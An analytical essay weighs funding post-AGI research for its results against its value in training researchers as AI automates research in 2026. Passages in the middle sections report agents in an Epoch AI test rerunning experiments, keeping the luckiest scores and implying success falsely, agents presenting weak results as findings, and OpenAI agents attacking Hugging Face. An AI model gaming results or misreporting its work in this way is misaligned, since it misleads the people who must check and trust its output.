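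In its 2026 funding announcement, *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview*, Longview said that much of what it wanted to fund was the same as a year earlier. But trade and other interactions between AI agents had become more important because agents were acting more independently, and interest had grown in how society should respond to AI that has moral status or seems to. This is some evidence that the questions change slowly enough for a paper written now to be useful in 2028, but not much evidence about 2040.

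Speculative research, like mathematics, consists mostly of arguments and needs no apparatus, so a reader should be able to take up a good result without visiting its author. This counts against applying the finding about trained people from laboratory science to this research. Papers that are easy to pass on can still go out of date because the future is uncertain. That uncertainty affects specialised experts as well.

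### When results are worth more than training

A simple model can compare the value of the research results with that of the training. Let p be the chance that the question survives in the form the research addresses, and K the value of having an answer if it does. Let q be the chance that the trainee will be in a position to use her training, and T the value the training adds if she is. Training is then the larger benefit when its expected value, q × T, is greater than that of the results, p × K.

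All the numbers in the next table are invented, and every project costs 10.

| Project | p | K | Results (p × K) | q | T | Training (q × T) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for a technology expected late, with some employers | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | 0.20 | 60 | 12 | 17 |
| The same, with almost no employers | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | 0.02 | 60 | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| Experiments on AI self-reports, using widely useful methods | 0.20 | 100 | 20 | 0.70 | 40 | 28 | 48 |
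| A clause for a treaty already under discussion | 0.60 | 100 | 60 | 0.10 | 60 | 6 | 66 |

Training is the larger benefit for the experiments and for the late technology with employers. Results are the larger benefit for the treaty clause, because the answer is needed soon. Results are also larger where there are almost no employers, but there the two benefits together are worth less than the project costs. A funder who asks only which benefit is larger could pay for a project that isn't worth it.

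A project that is worth more than it costs can still be the wrong choice. The late-technology project costs 10 and produces 17, a gain of 7. If a fellowship could train the same person equally well for 4, it would produce 12, a gain of 8, and would be the better choice.

If later researchers could be sure of the question, Ord's guess that early research is worth less than a tenth of later research would put p below 0.1. With K at 100 and T at 60, results are then worth less than 10, and training is the larger benefit whenever q is at least 17 per cent. Engineers would reach that threshold easily, but specialists in a field with only a handful of employers would find it hard to reach.

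If a trainee's skill is useful for only one question, she can use it only if that question survives, so q cannot be greater than p. Training can then be the larger benefit only if T, the value one person adds, is greater than K, the value of the answer itself. That is possible if she would answer many later versions of the question, but it is a strong assumption. In the first row q is four times p, which makes sense only if she can use her skills on other problems, or adapt when the problem arrives in a form that her old papers do not fit.

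Dafoe's argument for people depends on this ability to adapt. A plan written in advance is useless if circumstances change, while an expert can revise it. A funder who agrees should look for projects that leave q well above p, usually those whose methods and background apply elsewhere.

The two benefits are not always separate. Suppose the treaty clause has a 10 per cent chance of reaching the negotiators if its author only publishes it, and a 50 per cent chance if an expert they trust explains it. With p at 0.6 and K at 100, the paper alone is worth 6 and the paper with the expert is worth 30. The expert adds 24, but she would have nothing to explain without the paper. As with medical grants, there is no unique way to split the total between the two.

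In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a critic argued that nobody has shown how to keep superintelligent AI under control, and that other preparations are irrelevant because a takeover is likely. The critic put the risk of takeover at about 90 per cent. If the values of p and q do not already allow for that risk, including it would shrink every row of the table. The late-technology total would fall from 17 to 1.7 and the treaty total from 66 to 6.6, both below the cost of 10.

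A reply, apparently Moorhouse's, compared somebody who thinks the chance of takeover is 60 per cent with somebody who thinks it is 1 per cent. Other things being equal, work on everything except takeover is worth about 0.4 times as much (40/99) to the first person as to the second, so even this large disagreement changes its value by a factor of about 2.5. If the first person's estimate were 90 per cent, the factor would be about ten, which is enough to change most funding decisions. The chance of takeover lowers the value of results and of specialised training by the same proportion, but people with general research skills could switch to preventing a takeover.

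### When the answer is needed first

The strongest case for valuing research for its results, rather than for the people it trains, comes from decisions that will be hard to reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in March 2025 that major new agreements on the use of outer space were likely by around 2027, and that the last significant one had lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. Rules on asteroid mining could set a precedent for much larger claims later. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest terms that somebody could draft now, such as a requirement for broad international consent to missions beyond the solar system, or limits on claiming space resources that take effect only when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's.

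A doctorate takes about five years, so a student who began one in 2025 would probably finish after such an agreement, if it came on time. The same two philosophers think that space governance has a comparatively small community of experts, and that the task is to convince them of how much AI could change their subject. That requires good arguments, and some of those experts would also need to draft the agreement. Training new experts would help mainly with the next agreement.

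Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the United States and China. Before either has superintelligent AI, each might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's later resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of them, and so agree to share. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share. A country that wants such a deal needs a draft and a way to enforce it before then, and experts who finish training afterwards will be too late to help negotiate it.

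Decisions about digital minds may also come early. Longview says society may soon make lasting choices about the position of AI systems, whether or not it means to. MacAskill and Moorhouse say the most important work on the subject now is research on which rights would be desirable and under what conditions. They want the research for its answers, although it would also train people.

Longview sees the shortage of people as the main bottleneck, but it does not treat research in its own programme as mainly a means of training. It prefers work that could have concrete effects in the near or medium term, and is less likely to fund purely theoretical philosophy of mind unless it bears on practical questions. It selects project grants primarily on their likely impact, the applicants' record and interest, legal compliance and cost. For research fellowships, it looks for promising people who care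 about the subject, and asks for research plans only to help judge whether applicants fit that description.

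## What is the training worth if AI systems do the research?

A doctorate begun in January 2027 will probably end in 2032. Funding it as training makes sense only if trained researchers are still in demand then. That demand is less certain than it was, because the companies that build AI are trying to automate research and already use AI for much of their own.

### How much research AI does in late 2026

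In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also gives March 2028 as the company's target for having an automated AI researcher. By mid-August its agents (AI systems that work through a task on their own) were working 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human researchers. People still chose the priorities and decided which results to pursue. They also had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

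OpenAI's November update, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), OpenAI conceded that some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over.

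The same article reports that researchers who worked on the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September, credited people with all its core ideas. For its successor in November, they described working out some ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent. Researchers on later stages of training still credited people with every idea they named. Some complained that agents lacked taste in research, and one had no confidence that people would keep their lead for long.

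Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, published its own figure in September, which Engadget reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). Anthropic also let METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examine its research for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the findings, which METR published in November. Scores of Anthropic's models on standard tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the best internal model guessed that it made them about 12 times as productive. Since the rate of progress only about doubled, either they guessed too high or most of the work that AI speeds up is not what limits progress.

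Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He understood METR to have concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

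AI has done worse on tests of whole projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to run the model and additional money for experiments. The original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for the conference.

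The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed much the same directions as the human authors, but dismissed them after trials on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, spent less than half of their model budget, and presented weak negative results as findings. A second run on one of the questions, with an OpenAI model, failed in nearly all the same ways. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own methods.

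*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a stricter test by the research organisation Epoch AI. Agents had 3,000 hours on specialised processors to invent a method of training models that matched a recently published human one they had never seen. The best agent achieved 15 per cent of the published method's gain, after allowing for its slower training. Two agents also reran nearly identical experiments, kept the luckiest scores, and implied in their write-ups that they had succeeded when they had not. The researchers had to check every result by hand.

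The companies' figures and the independent tests are compatible, because people at OpenAI divide up the work, give agents the parts that suit them and step in when something goes wrong, while the outside tests left the agent to decide what was worth doing. AI currently carries out much of the research, and people supply most of the judgement. Both tests mostly used models that were no longer the newest when Owen and Bye published in October, so the gap may already be smaller.

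### How many years of use does training buy?

Training is an investment, and it pays back only while the skill is useful. Let L be the years the training takes and c its cost per year, including whatever the trainee would have produced in that time. Let U be the years in which she can use the skill afterwards, and a the extra value she produces in each of them because of the training. The training pays back if

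a × U ≥ c × L.

The years of use, U, depend on when AI can do the same work as well and more cheaply. OpenAI's target of March 2028 can serve as a fast forecast, although it is an ambition and covers only AI research. Slow forecasts can come from the survey that Ord used in 2014, which gave median dates of 2040 and 2050. Because the survey is old and many people now expect AI sooner, 2050 is a reasonable slow case.

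The doctorate in the table takes five and a half years. Astronomy doctorates at the University of Arizona typically take five to six, according to *Can LLMs Produce Original Astronomy Research in a Semester?* (2026). The fellowship's six-month length is an assumption. Both programs begin in January 2027. The break-even columns show how much extra value the trainee must produce in each year of use, as a percentage of the cost of one year of training.

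| AI matches the trained researcher | Doctorate: years of use | Doctorate: break-even | Fellowship: years of use | Fellowship: break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of March 2028 | 0 | never | 0.75 | 67% |
| Start of 2040 | 7.5 | 73% | 12.5 | 4% |
| Start of 2050 | 17.5 | 31% | 22.5 | 2% |

Under the fast forecast, the doctorate is a complete loss, at least as training for research. The student would have barely started research, since the first two years at Arizona include demanding coursework. The six-month fellowship could still pay for itself. If it cost $60,000 a year, the fellow would have to produce extra work worth about $40,000 a year for the remaining nine months.

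Some people expect AI to do the research even sooner. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote after METR's assessment that a naive extrapolation put fully self-improving AI less than a year away, though he added that the estimates might be wrong or progress might hit an obstacle. If the extrapolation held, the fellow would have less than five months to use what she learned in her six months of training.

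On the slow forecast, both kinds of training are easily worth their cost. Discounting at 3 per cent a year, the rate in the LHC calculation, raises the doctorate's break-even from 31 to about 44 per cent, which is still modest. A funder who thinks 2028 and 2050 equally likely should expect 8.75 years of use from a doctorate, which then breaks even at 63 per cent. Funders who are uncertain about AI therefore still have reason to fund some doctorates, but they should ask more of each one than they did when a new PhD could expect to use her training for 40 years.

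The fellowship looks better in every row partly because the comparison is unfair to the doctorate. A fellow usually has a doctorate already, so the fellowship adds to skills that somebody else paid for, and it probably adds less skill per year than a doctorate does. If nobody funded doctorates, there would eventually be no one to give fellowships to, though this would have little effect by 2028 and a large one only by 2045.

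### Too late or too early

In the table, a skill stops being useful when capable AI arrives. But skills for post-AGI problems are needed at roughly that time. Someone who trains now as an expert on the legal status of digital minds, for example, is supposed to be ready when those minds appear, and may be most useful in the few years before and after.

If the fast forecast is right, a student who starts a doctorate now will not be ready in time. If the slow one is right, she will be ready 17 years early, and if one in ten trained people leaves the subject each year, only about 16 per cent of her cohort will still be working on it in 2050. A funder who believed the slow forecast would do better to wait until the 2030s or 2040s to train people, when the problems will be clearer. Doctorates begun now provide the best reserve of specialists if the problems arrive between about 2032 and the early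 2040s.

Nobody knows whether AI systems will do the research. A series of short fellowships suits this uncertainty better than a single cohort of doctoral students, because the funder can decide every year whether to continue and can change the fellowships' subject. The argument for training first is therefore stronger for short training of people who already know how to do research than for long training of beginners. The comparison with basic research would instead suggest long training, since most of the evidence about trained people concerns doctorates.

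### Replacement

A trained researcher's value will probably rise before it falls, although the calculation so far has assumed that it stays constant until AI matches her and then drops to zero. Suppose that she spends 80 per cent of her time writing code and running experiments, and 20 per cent deciding what to do and whether to believe the results. If AI takes over the coding and experiments at almost no cost, she can spend all her time on those decisions and complete five times as many projects. Her judgement would then be worth five times as much until AI can make the decisions too.

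OpenAI similarly wrote in September that it expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. Between January and September, the number of weeks its staff spent on safety and alignment (making AI do what people intend) rose by 77 per cent, partly because it hired more people. Automation has not so far removed OpenAI's need for people in that field, although the company had a strong reason to move them there after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

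However, there are signs that trained people are becoming easier to do without. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's staff. Infobae describes another poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. Both questions were hypothetical, but someone fresh from a doctorate would probably fare worse in such a comparison than the mid-career engineer did.

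The skills most at risk from AI are those that have made people with doctorates attractive to employers. Physicists and mathematicians who left research for well-paid industries seem to have been hired partly for their programming and data analysis, which AI now does cheaply. Because research also taught general skills, funding it could be worthwhile even if the topic proved useless. That justification is weaker if those skills lose their market value too.

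### Judging what AI produces

If AI does the research and people still make the decisions, somebody has to tell good advice from bad. This is MacAskill and Moorhouse's reason for training decision-makers in advance, and the two outside tests of AI research support it. In Epoch's test, the write-ups contained few false statements but left out that the methods were useless or copied. A reader without a background in machine learning would probably have believed them.

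Judging research takes fewer people than doing it. One expert might check the work of a hundred agents, so the need for judges could justify a few very good experts but not a large training programme. The experts who graded the agents' papers for Kirgis and colleagues had spent months on the same questions. If judging well takes that much involvement, it can't be learned from a short course, and those few experts will need to do a good deal of research themselves.

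Post-AGI problems make judging AI systems' work both more important and harder. Owen and Bye could see from transcripts that the agents reran experiments to inflate their scores. But an official who gets an AI system's draft of property rules for the asteroid belt has no experiments to check. Careful argument may help her reject a bad draft, but it probably won't help her choose between two sensible ones.

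### An AI that has read everything

Papers have depended on trained people partly because readers need expertise, or "absorptive capacity", to find the right paper, trust it and apply it. An AI system that has read the whole literature might give anyone that capacity. A ministry with no space lawyers could then use a paper on space law that would otherwise have gone unread. This would strengthen the case for funding research for its results rather than for the people it trains, especially in speculative work, where written arguments may go decades without a reader.

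Epoch's test includes a small check on this idea. Owen and Bye also tried newer models that had probably seen the published method during training, and they gave Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models, the text of the paper. None scored as well as the original researchers. GPT-6 Astra did best, partially reconstructing the method. Physicists who tried to build the TEA laser from its published description had a similar problem. The test covered only one paper about one technique, but it suggests that AI systems too can have access to a published method and still fail to make it work.

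A legal or philosophical argument needs no such reconstruction, so AI may already read speculative work better than experimental work. But an AI system in 2035 that can understand an argument from 2027 perfectly could perhaps also produce it in an afternoon, which would make the paper unnecessary. The results most worth recording now are those that later AI could not recreate, such as observations of events that happen once.

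These effects can reverse a funding decision. In the earlier model, research on a technology expected late, with some employers for its experts, produced results worth 5 and training worth 12. If AI halves the trainee's chance of finding work that uses her skill, the training is worth 6. If AI readers also double the use people get from an answer, the results are worth 10 and become the larger benefit. If instead employers need her to vet AI advice, and this doubles the value of her training, the training is worth 24. These figures are all invented, and nobody has measured any of the three effects for research of this kind. The evidence from 2026 supports only the mildest claim, that trained people are one channel through which research brings benefits, because people still chose and checked the work. It can't show that they are the largest channel, or that they will be when a student starting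 now finishes.

### Do people learn less when AI does the work?

Even if trained researchers remain valuable, a student who lets AI do her research may not become one. The best evidence comes from randomised trials, none of which followed doctoral students.

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied almost a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. They randomly assigned classes to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a tutoring chatbot that gave hints and withheld answers, or with only their books and notes. During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent better than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127 per cent better. All the students then sat an exam without AI. Compared with students who had practised without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17 per cent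 worse, and those who had used the tutor did about the same.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a similar effect among programmers. The study recruited 52 of them, mostly junior, to complete tasks with a software library they had not used before, and half could use an AI assistant. The AI group finished only slightly faster, and the difference was not statistically significant. On a quiz soon afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill that someone supervising AI needs most.

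Programmers who left the coding to the assistant scored below 40 per cent on the quiz, while those who asked it for explanations, or wrote the code themselves and asked it only conceptual questions, scored 65 per cent or more. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main one because the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and the more curious ones may have learned more anyway.

AI can also improve learning. Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, taught each of 194 Harvard physics students one lesson in class and another at home with an AI tutor that the teachers had designed. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. But the lessons covered established physics, and the teachers had given the tutor the answers, which nobody could do for a research student working on an unanswered question.

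The three trials measured learning over minutes, hours or a school term, and none measured research judgement. They suggest that the harm comes from handing the thinking over to AI, and that funders can avoid some of it. A drop from 67 to 50 is a loss of about a quarter. If a doctoral student's training lost that much of its value, the break-even on the slow forecast would rise from 31 to 42 per cent.

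Trainees may also lose professional contacts, which no quiz would detect. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Coding agents answer such questions faster, but asking colleagues is also how people meet those they will call ten years later, as the Scottish laser builders did.

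In autumn 2025, a doctoral course on galaxies in Arizona had students use AI, instead of banning it, to find and complete their own research projects within a semester. *Can LLMs Produce Original Astronomy Research in a Semester?* describes the models as remarkably helpful for learning concepts, surveying the literature and quickly checking whether an idea was new, but lacking the taste that scientists develop over years of work. The class had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the students developed that taste more slowly than they would have without AI.

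### Students or machines?

Astrophysicists are now arguing about whether to give research to students or to AI. Astrophysics has almost no practical uses, so the argument is about what research is for. In *Why do we do astrophysics?*, Hogg (2026) assumes that AI will come to do the field's data analysis as well as people can. He rejects two extreme responses, which he calls "let-them-cook" and "ban-and-punish".

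Even on Hogg's account, letting AI do the research would produce new knowledge, feed the public's love of astronomy and cost less. He regards astrophysicists' funding as a gift from the public and from donors, which they have a duty not to waste. One project has already built tools to run the whole process, and its creators explicitly propose letting AI do the research.

Hogg's main objection is that nobody becomes an astrophysicist by reading. Students have to make new measurements and defend them, not just repeat old ones, so if AI does the work, there will eventually be no astrophysicists. He dislikes hearing that AI can do a task "better than a graduate student" because it treats students as labour, when the reason to give them work is that they learn from it. He thinks this learning matters more than any short-term result, since astrophysics cannot cure anyone.

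Hogg also calculates that AI could write papers 100 million to a billion times as fast as one person, which would leave astronomers unable to read, check and cite the relevant work. He concedes that this is probably wrong, because there may not be a billion good ideas a year. *Astrophysics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence powered by Large Language Models* (2026), a reply, argues that many of the alarming scenarios come from a mistaken underlying assumption that doing astrophysics means writing papers. Hogg, however, holds that astrophysics is roughly its literature, and regards skills that never reach the page as practice. If the reply is right, a flood of machine-written papers would be a nuisance but need not stop people from doing astrophysics.

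Hogg objects almost as strongly to a ban on AI. He argues that it would violate academic freedom, handicap young researchers who need to publish, and force departments to police their members. The only policy he offers in between is disclosure, but he likes a colleague's rule of thumb that researchers should use AI only as they would use a colleague who is not a co-author. They might ask her to help speed up their code, but not to write it.

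Hogg includes trained people in his list of benefits. Few of his own doctoral students become research astrophysicists, and most people with doctorates in the subject go into technology, finance or engineering. A colleague at Germany's Max Planck Society told him that it supports astrophysics explicitly to produce this technical workforce. But he also says that AI can already do data science, which is much of what those employers pay for. He doesn't reconcile this with the workforce benefit, which a funder with the Max Planck Society's motive would need to do.

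Cheap AI research also weakens the economic case for training people through research. Suppose a doctoral project costs 100 and yields results worth 60 and training worth 60, so it is worth funding. If AI could produce the same results for 5, the student's results would be worth only 5 to the funder, and the whole project would be worth 65. The funder should then pay for the project only if the training is worth at least 95, rather than 60, and nobody can provide that training more cheaply.

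Hogg's argument for putting students first is less compelling in a science with practical uses, as he partly concedes. A patient waiting for a drug gains nothing when a student spends three years on work AI could do in a week. Research on post-AGI problems lies somewhere between sciences with practical uses and those without, because a good answer about the rights of digital minds could matter enormously, but nobody can use it yet.

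Students and AI systems can share the work. A student could write her own analysis of a voting rule for copyable minds, then ask an AI system to criticize it, and only then see what the AI would have proposed. The order matters because the high school students and programmers who got answers first learned least. The AI's criticism would also give a tiny field some of the outside criticism it lacks. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI agents could not write an acceptable paper, but the AI reviewers found many of the faults in their drafts that human experts later found.
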